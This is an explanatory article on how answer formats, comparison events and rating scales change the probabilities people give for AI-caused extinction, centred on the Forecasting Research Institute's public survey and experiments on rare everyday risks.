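# How the answer format shapes small probabilities of AI catastrophe in surveys

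## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe measures

Since at least 2016, survey researchers have been asking how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Their respondents, who include AI researchers, practised forecasters and the general public, have given answers such as 5%, 0.38% or 1 in 30 million. People who follow the debate call such a number a "p(doom)". Its size depends partly on the response format, which is the form the answer has to take. Many questionnaires call for a percentage. In others, the respondent fills in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", moves a slider, ticks a category, or names a year instead of a probability.

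In an interview, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), illustrated the problem with a story about Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). A journalist had asked Khan for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. She answered that she had to be an optimist and would hedge on the side of lower risk. Asked whether she meant zero, she said, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." The wording is Karger's paraphrase of a conversation on the podcast *Hard Fork* (The New York Times, 2023, *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition*).

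Fifteen percent is about 1 in 7, only slightly less than the chance of rolling a six on a die. That is a strange number from someone who has just said she is optimistic about humanity's survival. Karger thinks that very smart people can be miscalibrated about unlikely events (their numbers don't match how often such events happen), and that Khan took 15% for a suitably optimistic figure. He may be right, but Khan may also have meant 15% and thought it low compared with the numbers other people were quoting, or she may have had no number in mind until the journalist asked for one. Something similar apparently happens inside AI companies. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) there can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

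A person's belief about AI catastrophe is distinct from their report of it. The belief is how likely they think the event is, however precisely or vaguely they have thought about it. The report is the number they say or type after translating that belief into the response format.

Describing the risk in words would be no safer. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, pointed out that "AI risk is high" might mean 2%, which is high given the stakes, or 40%, or 80%. Numbers remove that ambiguity only if people convert their opinions into numbers consistently, and a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* doubted that they do. The commenter wrote that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels like a low estimate and a 1-in-1,000 chance feels like a high one, though the two are equal. The commenter suspected that some people just think extinction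 from AI is possible but extremely unlikely, and give wildly different numbers for that opinion depending on the format.

Everyday forecasts can be checked against what happens, but this is much harder for very small probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. If each event in a set has a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none of them will happen, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the person who said 1% or the person who said one in a million was closer.

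Researchers can still test whether the format matters by splitting respondents at random into two groups, asking both about the same event, and changing only the form of the answer. Random assignment makes the two groups' beliefs about equal on average, so if their reports differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the format. This format effect shows that at least one of the formats shifts people's answers, but not which format brings those answers closer to their beliefs, let alone to the truth. Karger advised anyone who uses such figures in a model to allow for extra uncertainty, because he and his colleagues could not say whether the results reflected "choices of elicitation or true beliefs".

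### Percentages, 1-in-X chances and odds

A percentage expresses a probability as a number of chances out of 100. A 1-in-X answer expresses it as one chance out of X, so a larger X means a smaller probability. Dividing 100 by the percentage gives X, so 5% is 1 in 20.

People in this debate often loosely call 1-in-X answers "odds". Strictly, odds compare the chance that an event will happen with the chance that it won't, so a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to (1 − *p*). A 5% probability, or 1 in 20, corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. The two notations differ clearly at 50% (1 in 2 versus odds of 1 to 1), but they are nearly the same for very small probabilities, so the loose usage causes little confusion there.

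| Percentage | 1-in-X | Odds, for to against | Base-10 logarithm of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | −0.3 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | −1.3 |
| 0.38% | about 1 in 263 | about 1 to 262 | −2.4 |
| 0.0000033% | 1 in 30 million | 1 to 29,999,999 | −7.5 |

The last column places each probability on a logarithmic scale, where each whole step is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. So 1% and 0.1% are one order of magnitude apart, and so are 0.1% and 0.01%. If the median answer (the middle one when the answers are ranked) is 2% in one group and 0.002% in another, the format effect is a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude.

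Linear and logarithmic scales treat small probabilities very differently. On a ten-centimetre linear scale from 0% to 100%, the gap between 0.1% and 1 in 30 million is a tenth of a millimetre, too small for any respondent to mark with a pencil or a mouse. On a logarithmic scale, the same gap is longer than the distance from 0.1% to 100%. When respondents type a percentage instead, those who stick to whole numbers can't give an answer between 0% and 1%, and expressing 1 in 30 million takes five zeros after the decimal point. In the 1-in-X format, each tenfold decrease in probability adds one zero to X.

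A mistake of one percentage point is proportionally larger when the probability is small. Someone who believes 50% and reports 51% has overstated the risk by a fiftieth, but someone who believes 0.1% and reports 1.1% has reported eleven times the risk they believe. An equal understatement can't offset this second error, because a probability can't be below zero.

Whether differences between stated probabilities matter depends on how the numbers are used. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained why a mathematician might join an AI safety effort by multiplying the reduction in risk by the number of people alive. Cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves over eight million lives in expectation. With a round population of eight billion, the same calculation for the figures in the table gives 400 million expected deaths at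 a 5% risk, about 30 million at 0.38%, and roughly 270 at 1 in 30 million. Someone who sincerely believed the risk was 1 in 30 million could not make sense of Gowers's proposal, because there would not be 0.1 percentage points of risk to remove.

Karger advised looking at both differences and ratios. Differences in percentage points reflect absolute risk, which a government needs to know if it aims to keep a danger under 1% or 5%. Ratios can reveal disagreements that look small in percentage points. In a later FRI project, 22 people who had thought hard about AI split into a worried group, which put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and a sceptical group, which put it at 0.1%. Those estimates differ by about 25 percentage points and by a factor of 250. If the worried group had said 2.5%, the gap would have been only 2.4 points, but the estimates would still have differed by a factor of 25.

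### When the event changes too

A difference between estimates can be attributed to the answer format only if the questions asked about the same event. Much of the scatter in published figures arises because people were answering different questions.

As is typical, the probabilities that Axios collected in September 2026 refer to different outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had given 10% to 20% for AI causing human extinction, without a deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes less severe than extinction. A person with stable beliefs should give different numbers for these outcomes. Extinction can't be more likely than a broader category of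 disaster that includes it, and a disaster by 2100 can't be less likely than the same disaster by 2050. "Disempowerment", in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, is a separate outcome.

A stated probability of AI catastrophe can change greatly with the definition of catastrophe, even when the answer format stays the same. In May and June 2026, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* forecast the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions) said 70%. A single-digit figure for extinction would not show that experts are inconsistent, because extinction is a much narrower event.

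The time frame can matter just as much. FRI asked the 22 people from the worried and sceptical groups about the next 1,000 years, and widened the outcome to include a collapse of at least half the human population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%, a ratio of 4 to 3, whereas their earlier estimates had differed 250-fold. Karger concluded that much of the disagreement was about timing.

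It is sometimes unclear whether a change in wording changes the event being forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The dates for occupations were more than sixty years later, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have been reacting to the wording alone, or they may have pictured something different, such as physical work or employers adopting the machines. In either case, the gap isn't a format effect, since people answered both questions in the same formats. It is still a warning that respondents can read a lot into a definition.

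### The two main sources

Many of the expert figures that people quote come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The October 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, who had all published in the previous year in one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The 2022 round had 738 respondents and drew only on NeurIPS and ICML. Respondents mostly answered by picking a point on a verbal scale, giving a probability or naming a future year. The team often gave randomly chosen subsets different versions of a question to guard against effects of wording. To keep the survey short, it showed each person only some of the topics, so a headline figure usually rests on fewer than 2,778 answers. The question about machines doing every task had 1,714. The journal version, *Thousands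 of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025 with the names in a new order (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues). It adds that most groups responded at similar rates, and gives the catastrophe results as a range, "depending on how we asked". The respondents know AI research but, as Grace and colleagues concede, that does not make them skilled at forecasting.

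FRI took almost the opposite approach in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), using few people and a lot of time. From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters, split roughly evenly between superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, biological risk and nuclear war, gave probabilities for disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, and they asked separately about "extinction" and "catastrophe", the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters first answered alone, then revised their numbers in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had said. They wrote out their reasons at each stage. The organisers paid for accuracy on the short-run questions. That could not work for 2100, so they asked forecasters to state their beliefs without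 a reward, and separately paid them for predicting other participants' answers. The headline figures report the unrewarded beliefs. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, presents the first results and acknowledges limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

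Neither group is a random sample of a larger population, and in the XPT, selection may have biased the estimates in both directions. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement quotes the tournament's report as saying that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk. But Karger thought that the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were simply wrong, and he said some of them would rather do crossword puzzles. Both who takes part and the answer format can shift a median, and only random assignment can separate the two effects. FRI varied the format among members of the public it recruited online, but not among the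 tournament's experts and superforecasters.

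## Percentages against 1-in-X answers in the XPT public survey

Alongside the tournament, FRI put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he wanted a comparison group of ordinary people. He also wanted to know whether seeing the true probabilities of some rare events would change their forecasts of extinction.

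FRI first asked for percentages. The median respondent gave human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance and extinction caused by AI a 2% chance. Both numbers fall between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). Karger first wondered whether the tournament had taught him anything he couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

FRI then went back to the same sample with a different kind of question. Before answering, respondents saw ten comparison events, which are events of known probability. A fair coin has a 1-in-2 chance of landing tails, a person has a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and a random newborn has a 1-in-10-million chance of becoming US president. Respondents then estimated each risk in the 1-in-X format. Their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 fell well below the earlier ones, and so did their estimates of extinction:

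| Event by 2100 | Median percentage | Median 1-in-X answer | Size of the drop | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold | 400 million, then about 530 |
| AI-caused extinction | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold | 160 million, then about 270 |

Both drops are just under six orders of magnitude. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, thought the size of the effect had surprised everyone on the team. The team had considered framing effects a lot when designing the tournament, but hadn't spent much time on this one.

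### What the medians can and can't tell

At 1 in 30 million, AI-caused extinction is a hundred times less likely than dying from lightning, and a third as likely as a given newborn becoming US president. The median for AI-caused extinction was two fifths of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and half of it in the 1-in-X format. The ratio between the two medians therefore changed much less than the medians themselves. Two pairs of medians are thin evidence, but they suggest that respondents had a similar rough idea of how the risks compare in both formats, even though they gave much lower probabilities for both risks in the 1-in-X format.

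The median can fall 600,000-fold without a typical respondent dividing their answer by 600,000. Suppose five people answer 0%, 0.000001%, 2%, 5% and 20%, so the median is 2%. If only the middle person switches to 1 in 30 million, the median falls 600,000-fold, although the other four haven't changed their minds. Karger said that the public changed their beliefs a lot, so the real shift was probably much broader than in this example. FRI has published the responses to its public surveys in its data repository, *xpt lib*, where anyone can see how the answers are spread around the medians.

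The percentage survey also asked for the year in which humanity will go extinct. According to FRI's Bridget Williams, the median answer was 2500. If respondents meant the year by which extinction is as likely as not, and the risk is the same every year, that median implies a chance of about 11% by 2100, which is fairly close to the 5% they gave directly. Under the same assumptions, a 1-in-15-million chance by 2100 would mean that extinction becomes as likely as not only after some 800 million years. Respondents might instead have expected nearly all the danger to come after 2100, in which case the year they named is weaker evidence of the risk they expected before then. Still, that year fits the percentages far better than it fits the 1-in-X answers.

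That agreement means little if the respondents were guessing both times. A commenter under Williams's post suspected that they had imagined an extinction scenario and named a year for it, without thinking about a range of possible dates. Their other answers give this some support. The median respondent expected only 9 billion more people to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that number in about 70 years, centuries before 2500. Williams called the figure overly pessimistic but couldn't explain it, because the public survey hadn't collected any reasons.

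The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored some of the short-run forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the educated public sample was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median tournament participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. The people whose answers moved so far were much weaker forecasters than those in the tournament, so the size of their shift is a poor guide to how far experts would move.

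### Three changes at once

Between the two rounds, FRI changed the answer format, added the comparison events, and questioned people who had already answered once. The drop reflects all of these changes together, and the two medians are not enough to separate their effects. As a result, people have interpreted the drop differently. Karger presents it as an effect of the comparison events, while some forum readers took it as a test of percentages against odds.

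The 1-in-X format alone could have lowered the answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a "5% chance" as less likely or less risky than "1 in 20 people". If this also applies when people produce numbers, someone who sees a slight danger would give a smaller probability in the 1-in-X format than in percentages. That would be consistent with the forum commenter's impression that 0.1% felt low and 1 in 1,000 felt high.

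There are reasons not to rely on this finding too heavily. It concerns people reading numbers rather than giving them, and it concerns frequencies, where the reader can picture one patient among twenty. Human extinction happens to everybody or to nobody, so there is no such group to picture. A tendency to find 1 in 20 somewhat more alarming than 5% is also a much smaller effect than a 600,000-fold difference.

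The same paper gives conflicting advice for a survey like FRI's. It favours frequencies over percentages for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it warns communicators against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, and FRI's list set several of these side by side. Readers could easily mistake a larger X for a larger chance.

Karger's explanation starts with the comparison events. He suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, or perhaps even between 5% and 1 in a million. A list of real events gives them a scale. Someone who wrote 2% in the first round can see that this makes AI-caused extinction 6,000 times as likely as their own death from lightning, and may decide that they didn't mean that.

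But the list could also work as an anchor, pulling answers towards its numbers whether or not they are informative. Someone who has just read "1 in 10 million" might write a number in the millions without comparing any risks. The median would fall either way, but the new answers would better reflect what people believe only if they had used the list to compare risks.

In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance, in the 1-in-X format, that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed that it was lower than 1 in a million. He then told her the figure for lightning as a comparison. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, because of allergies, and moved to 1 in 70,000. Karger thought the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. Her answer rose at least fourteenfold after one example, with no change in format. This shows that a rare comparison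 event can raise an answer as well as lower it, but it's one person's guess, and Karger said he didn't know whether examples would improve forecasts on average.

Asking the question twice may also have affected the result. Respondents who see the same question again, now with a list of very unlikely events, can reasonably take this as a hint that their first number was too high. Some may also have thought more about extinction between surveys. And unless everyone returned, the second median comes from a slightly different group. Repetition seems unlikely to have caused most of such a large drop, but FRI would need a group that answered twice in percentages without seeing examples to measure its share.

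It's also possible that the first answers were inflated. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explained that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked about them. On that view, the percentage survey created some of the concern it recorded. But the follow-up also asked people to think about extinction, so this tendency can't explain the drop unless the new format or the examples counteracted it.

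### With the rarest examples removed

FRI later surveyed the public again with a list that left out the lowest-probability events. Several respondents gave AI-caused extinction the lowest probability still on the list. This is the most direct evidence from the survey that the examples affect the answers, since some people evidently took their numbers from the list. Karger didn't say how many people "several" meant, so it could be a handful or a large minority.

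He wasn't sure how to interpret these respondents' answers. They may be very miscalibrated, or they may be trying to say that they think the risk is very low.

The readings have different consequences for the headline number. A respondent who considers AI-caused extinction about as unlikely as anything could be writes 10 million if the rarest event on the list has a probability of 1 in 10 million, but 300,000 if the rarest is death from lightning. Their stated probability is 33 times higher in the second case, though their opinion is the same. Their answer shows only that they put extinction at the bottom of the list, and the researchers chose how low the list went. A badly calibrated respondent, by contrast, means the number literally but has a poor grasp of how rare a 1-in-300,000 event is.

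Morris mentions a method that might help to tell these people apart. It comes from psychophysics, the study of how people's judgements relate to physical quantities such as weight or brightness. Forecasters say whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the chance of a lightning strike, instead of producing a number themselves. Someone who answered 1 in 300,000 and meant it should say "lower" when the comparison is 1 in 1,000 and "higher" when it is 1 in 10 million. Someone who only wanted to say "very low" would probably keep answering "lower" as the comparisons got rarer.

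Copying from the list can't fully explain the answers in the original follow-up. The median for AI-caused extinction was a third of the chance of a newborn becoming president, and the median for extinction from any cause was twice the median for AI, so respondents near the middle were not all repeating the presidential figure. They could still have started from that figure and gone a little lower, in which case the list would still explain most of their answer.

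### How to separate the format from the examples

Readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about whether the switch to odds or the list of example events had lowered the estimates more. One called the result "incredibly strong evidence of anchoring bias" and thought the bias went both ways, because people who see percentages anchor on the range from 1 to 99. Another replied that a long list of improbable events should have a larger effect than a switch from percentages to odds, and offered a small bet on it. The first reader expected estimates to drop even with very few examples, and argued that in everyday life people see odds when the chances are tiny, as in a lottery, and percentages when the chances are between about 5% and 95%, as in an election.

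One result from the percentage survey doesn't fit well with the idea of a 1-to-99 range. The median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, so respondents could go far below 1% in the percentage format when the deadline was close. Their median for 2050 was 1%, a thousand times higher. They may have expected the danger to grow that fast, or they may have given a tiny number when extinction seemed out of the question and an ordinary small percentage once it seemed possible.

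The reader who had offered the bet also proposed an experiment that would cross the two factors. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the rare events, with lightning given as 0.0003% and the presidency as 0.00001%. The other would answer in the 1-in-X format after seeing common events: a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a die landing on 5 (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9), a randomly chosen American adult identifying as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender (1 in 14), and a lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

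| Answer format | No examples | Common examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | FRI's first survey: 2% for AI | Not yet proposed | Proposed on the forum |
| 1-in-X | Not yet proposed | Proposed on the forum | FRI's follow-up: 1 in 30 million for AI |

If the format caused the drop, the percentage group should stay near 2% despite seeing the examples of rare events, and the 1-in-X group should still give odds of 1 in millions. If the examples caused it, the percentage group should fall far below 2% and the 1-in-X group should stay near it. The drop might also require both changes, in which case neither group's answers would come near 1 in 30 million.

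The proposed groups cannot fully separate the effect of the 1-in-X format from that of the common examples. The rarest event among those examples has a probability of 1 in 100, and Karger's later variant suggests that some people would choose that figure just because it is the lowest listed. A 1-in-X group with common examples could therefore give high answers even if the format alone produces very low ones. Adding a 1-in-X group that sees no examples would solve this problem. Randomly assigning new respondents to every group would also remove the effect of asking the same people twice. Some studies have already separated the scale from the examples, but they asked about rare everyday dangers with known rates, so their questions had right answers.

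In a comment under Morris's post, Stan Pinsent suggested a design without comparison events, in which respondents first choose an order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then narrow it down. Respondents would still see ranges chosen by somebody else, though, and they might treat the lowest range as Karger's respondents treated the lowest example. Pinsent also proposed showing people what their answers imply and letting them amend them. Someone who had said 5% for extinction could learn that this equals 1 in 20, and someone who had said 1 in 15 million could learn that this is fifty times smaller than the risk of dying from lightning. If people then changed their answers, the changes would give some evidence of which number they had meant.

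Until somebody runs such an experiment, anyone using the public's figures has to decide what to do with two incompatible medians. Morris describes how some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller forecast of a catastrophe as if it were the larger one. Pinsent objected that people hardly ever think about events as rare as 0.000001%, so they are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse.

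It matters which answer is wrong, because the larger number dominates any average of the two. A government that gave equal weight to 2% and 1 in 30 million would put the risk at 1%, or 80 million expected deaths. To get below 1 in a million, it would have to be about 99.995% sure that the 2% was wrong. This calculation assumes that 2% was a serious estimate. The survey is weak evidence for that, because the respondents were recruited online and their forecasts of future births didn't fit their date for extinction.

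## Experiments on rare risks with known rates

Nobody can look up whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is the better answer for AI-caused extinction, but mortality statistics show how often lightning kills people. By asking about lightning, researchers can measure how much answers differ between two formats and which format produces more accurate ones. In the basic experiment Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, researchers put someone in a room with a piece of paper, ask for the chance that a falling fridge or a lightning strike will kill a person, and vary how they ask.

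### Scales and examples in the same study

*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) reports three experiments on low-likelihood hazards. A risk ladder lists hazards in order of probability so that readers can see where an unfamiliar risk belongs. Researchers had studied ladders as a way to explain risks. Persoskie and Downs tested whether ladders also help people estimate the probabilities themselves.

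Respondents estimated the hazards on different numeric scales, including "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Both of these scales can express any probability (1 in 50,000 is the same as 2 in 100,000), but a smaller risk means a larger x on the first and a smaller x on the second. The first experiment tested the effect of seeing a risk ladder, and the other two tested the effect of seeing comparison risks.

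The type of scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and neither the ladder nor the comparison risks weakened this effect. The comparison risks tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates for more likely hazards less.

These two results are compatible. In a hypothetical example, people put the probability of a hazard at 1 in 1,000 on one scale and 1 in 100,000 on another. After seeing a list of rare events, they answer 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million. Both answers are ten times lower than before, but they still differ by a factor of 100.

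These experiments make it hard to attribute the drop in FRI's public survey to the format or the examples alone, since both changed together. The examples probably lowered the answers, and the 1-in-X format probably changed them too, even with the examples in view. If so, people who see the rare events and answer in percentages should give estimates below 2% but far above 1 in 30 million. This is only a prediction, because the experiments compared "1 in x" with "x in 100,000" rather than percentages with 1-in-X, and they asked about everyday hazards rather than extinction.

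Persoskie and Downs also checked whether the probabilities people gave agreed with their risk ratings on other types of scale. Someone who rates one hazard as much riskier than another should also give it a higher probability. Ladders and comparison risks did not improve this agreement. They made estimates of rare events less exaggerated, but there was no sign that the estimates better reflected what people thought about each hazard.

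If people overestimate a rare hazard, any list that lowers their answers will make them more accurate. But nobody knows whether people's starting answers about AI-caused extinction are too high, so a lower answer isn't an improvement just because it is lower.

### Reading a chance and writing one

Psychologists have repeatedly found that a "1 in X" chance seems likelier to readers than an equal chance in another form. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, review several examples and add an experiment with real money:

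| Decision | 1-in-X version | Equivalent version | Effect of the 1-in-X version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an imagined trip because of an infectious disease | 1 in 13 | 10 in 130 | More people would cancel |
| Holidaying in a country with COVID-19 | 1 in 3,811 people infected | 26 in 100,000 | People were less inclined to go |
| Buying a lottery ticket | 1 in 27 chance of winning | 37 in 1,000, or 3.7% | More people preferred to buy |
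| Gambling with a real £1 | 1 in 20 chance of losing it | 5 in 100 | Fewer people gambled |

In the money experiment, participants received £1 and either gave up a few pence for certain or took a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. The gamble lost 5 pence on average. When the certain loss was also 5 pence, fewer people gambled when the chance of losing was written as "1 in 20" than as "5 in 100". This held whether the researchers described the gamble abstractly, described a bowl of tickets, or added a picture of the tickets. The effect remained when the certain loss rose to 6 pence, which made the gamble the better deal, but disappeared at 7 pence.

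Those amounts give a rough idea of the size of the effect. A person who cares only about the average loss would refuse the gamble at 6 pence if the chance of losing felt higher than 6%, and at 7 pence if it felt higher than 7%. The true chance was 5%, so it would have to feel more than a fifth higher than it was in the first case, and more than two fifths higher in the second. This calculation is crude because real people also care about risk itself, but it suggests an exaggeration of some tens of per cent, whereas the drop in FRI's survey was 600,000-fold.

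FRI's respondents nevertheless gave far smaller chances in the 1-in-X format. The two findings are compatible because readers form an impression from the number they are given, whereas survey respondents start with an impression and choose a number to match it. Someone who would call a risk 5% might feel that "1 in 20" overstates their worry and write "1 in 30" instead.

This explains the direction but only a little of the size. The rest may have more to do with which numbers are easy to write. People tend not to use percentages below 1, even when the instructions allow them, so the lowest nonzero answer many people will give is 1%, or 1 in 100. On an "x in 100,000" scale, the lowest nonzero whole number means 1 in 100,000. The 1-in-X format has no such floor. "One in a million" is an everyday phrase for something that hardly ever happens, and 1 in a billion is about as easy to write.

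In tests with ordinary respondents, the 1-in-X format performs poorly and people find it very difficult to use. For instance, a respondent who types a big number to express a big danger reports a tiny probability. These tests are evidence against Pinsent's suggestion, in the comment under Morris's post, that 1-in-X might be a more natural way to think about small probabilities. The lower answers are not necessarily the more carefully considered ones.

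Another bias runs opposite to the 1-in-X effect. People who want to draw a red jelly bean tend to prefer a tray with 30 red beans among 100 to one with 3 among 10, although the chances are equal. They favor the larger numbers, whereas in the 1-in-X effect "1 in 20" seems more likely than "5 in 100". In the jelly-bean experiments people compare two options side by side, while in most studies of the 1-in-X effect they judge one number at a time. Pighin and colleagues say that research has yet to establish exactly when each bias prevails. One proposed explanation of the 1-in-X effect is that a single case is easy to imagine.

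### What the bee sting shows

The true rate for bee and wasp stings is around 1 in 50,000. Rodriguez first guessed below 1 in a million, which was at least 20 times too low. After she heard the figure for lightning, she guessed 1 in 70,000, which was too low by a factor of only 1.4.

Karger's question mentioned 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 as possible answers. Rodriguez's first answer was at least ten times lower than the lowest of these, so she evidently didn't just pick one of them. Once she decided that stings were a greater risk than lightning, she had a lower bound of 1 in 300,000, which ruled out her first answer. Karger then suggested bicycle accidents, which she agreed were more likely to kill than stings. A figure for those would have given her an upper bound as well.

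Rodriguez may also have given her first answer because she had a single year in mind. She had asked whether the question was about dying from a sting at any point in a person's life, and Karger's reply began with data on how people die in a specific year. Spread over a life of about 80 years, a 1-in-50,000 risk is roughly 1 in 4 million per year, so "lower than one in a million" would be correct for a single year. If so, the lightning figure might have shown her which kind of number Karger wanted, as well as giving her a sense of scale.

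That second benefit would only partly carry over to questions about extinction. A list of lifetime risks can show respondents what a 1-in-300,000 chance looks like, but a question about extinction by 2100 covers a different period. Rodriguez could also compare stings with lightning because she knew something about both, including about allergies. A person comparing lightning with AI-caused extinction has no equivalent knowledge to use.

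### Magnifying the range below 1%

A magnifier scale is a line from 0% to 100% with a magnifying glass over the part between 0% and 1%. The glass enlarges that part so respondents can mark probabilities that would otherwise be indistinguishable from 0%. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005) write in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* that its purpose was to reduce exaggerated perceptions of unlikely health events.

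People gave a median estimate of 1 in 100 for the chance of parenting sextuplets on an ordinary linear scale, and 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier scale. Their estimates for common events, such as catching a cold in the next year, were the same on both scales. The lower estimate for sextuplets is clearly more accurate, because if one parent in a hundred had them, most people would know a family with sextuplets.

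This may be the most useful result in the literature on everyday risks for the argument about FRI's survey, because a change of scale moved a median by three orders of magnitude. That is about half the distance between 2% and 1 in 30 million on a logarithmic scale. It makes it much more plausible that the response format caused a large share of the difference between those two figures in FRI's survey. It doesn't show that the 1-in-X format has an effect of the same size, or that people react to extinction as they do to sextuplets.

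Answers of exactly 0% are also hard to interpret. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, pointed out that some people say 0% because they feel invulnerable, while others are rounding down from a small chance that they take seriously. They asked people for the probability of catching H1N1 influenza (swine flu) and of dying from it once infected. People could answer more precisely between 0% and 1%, so those who would have rounded down could give their small estimate instead. In a survey on AI, the same option would separate respondents who consider extinction impossible from those who would put it at 0.1%.

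A linear scale may reduce some careless answers even without a magnifying glass. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned a nationally representative Dutch sample to one of three formats: typing a percentage, marking a linear scale, or marking a linear scale on which a magnifier appeared after a click. The questions were about dying, getting the flu and other health events. Both visual scales reduced the use of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people less comfortable with numbers. Respondents liked the survey with the plain linear scale best.

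Bruine de Bruin and Carman judged validity by whether the answers correlated with health behaviour and outcomes. All three formats passed this test, and where they differed, the visual scales seemed slightly better. This suggests that the right people gave higher answers, but it is little evidence that the probabilities were the right size. If every respondent's probability were a thousand times too high, dividing them all by a thousand would leave the correlation unchanged. Two formats can therefore seem equally valid on this test even when their answers differ by a factor of a thousand, the kind of difference that matters for AI catastrophe.

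Magnified scales can also mislead. *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale*, from IMI PROTECT, a European project on the safety of medicines, attributes the problem to putting a logarithmic section inside an ordinary scale. People may think that cutting a risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 achieves the same as cutting it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, although among a thousand people the first cut spares 90 and the second spares 9.

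### Steps, rankings and logarithmic scales

Pinsent's stepwise method, in which people pick an order of magnitude before giving a number, doesn't need a picture and, as he noted, doesn't depend on how much the respondent knows about lightning. He proposed it without data. The closest evidence comes from the magnifier scale, on which people also find the right region before giving a finer answer. Its results suggest that people will use the range below 1% if the survey lays it out for them, but they don't show that answering in steps helps.

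Ranking a risk against known events requires even less of respondents, who only have to say "higher" or "lower" and don't have to write a number. Suppose that all anyone knows about the bee sting at first is that the chance lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 million. The correct answer is "lower" when the comparison is a 1-in-10,000 event, and "higher" when it is lightning, at 1 in 300,000. Those two answers reduce a millionfold range to a thirtyfold one.

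The method relies on people making each comparison correctly, and an early mistake puts every later question in the wrong range. In Persoskie and Downs's experiments, seeing comparison risks didn't make people's numbers agree more closely with their other ratings, which is some reason for caution. But those respondents still had to give numbers afterward. A method that uses only "higher" and "lower" might avoid the effect of the numeric scale and would be worth testing separately.

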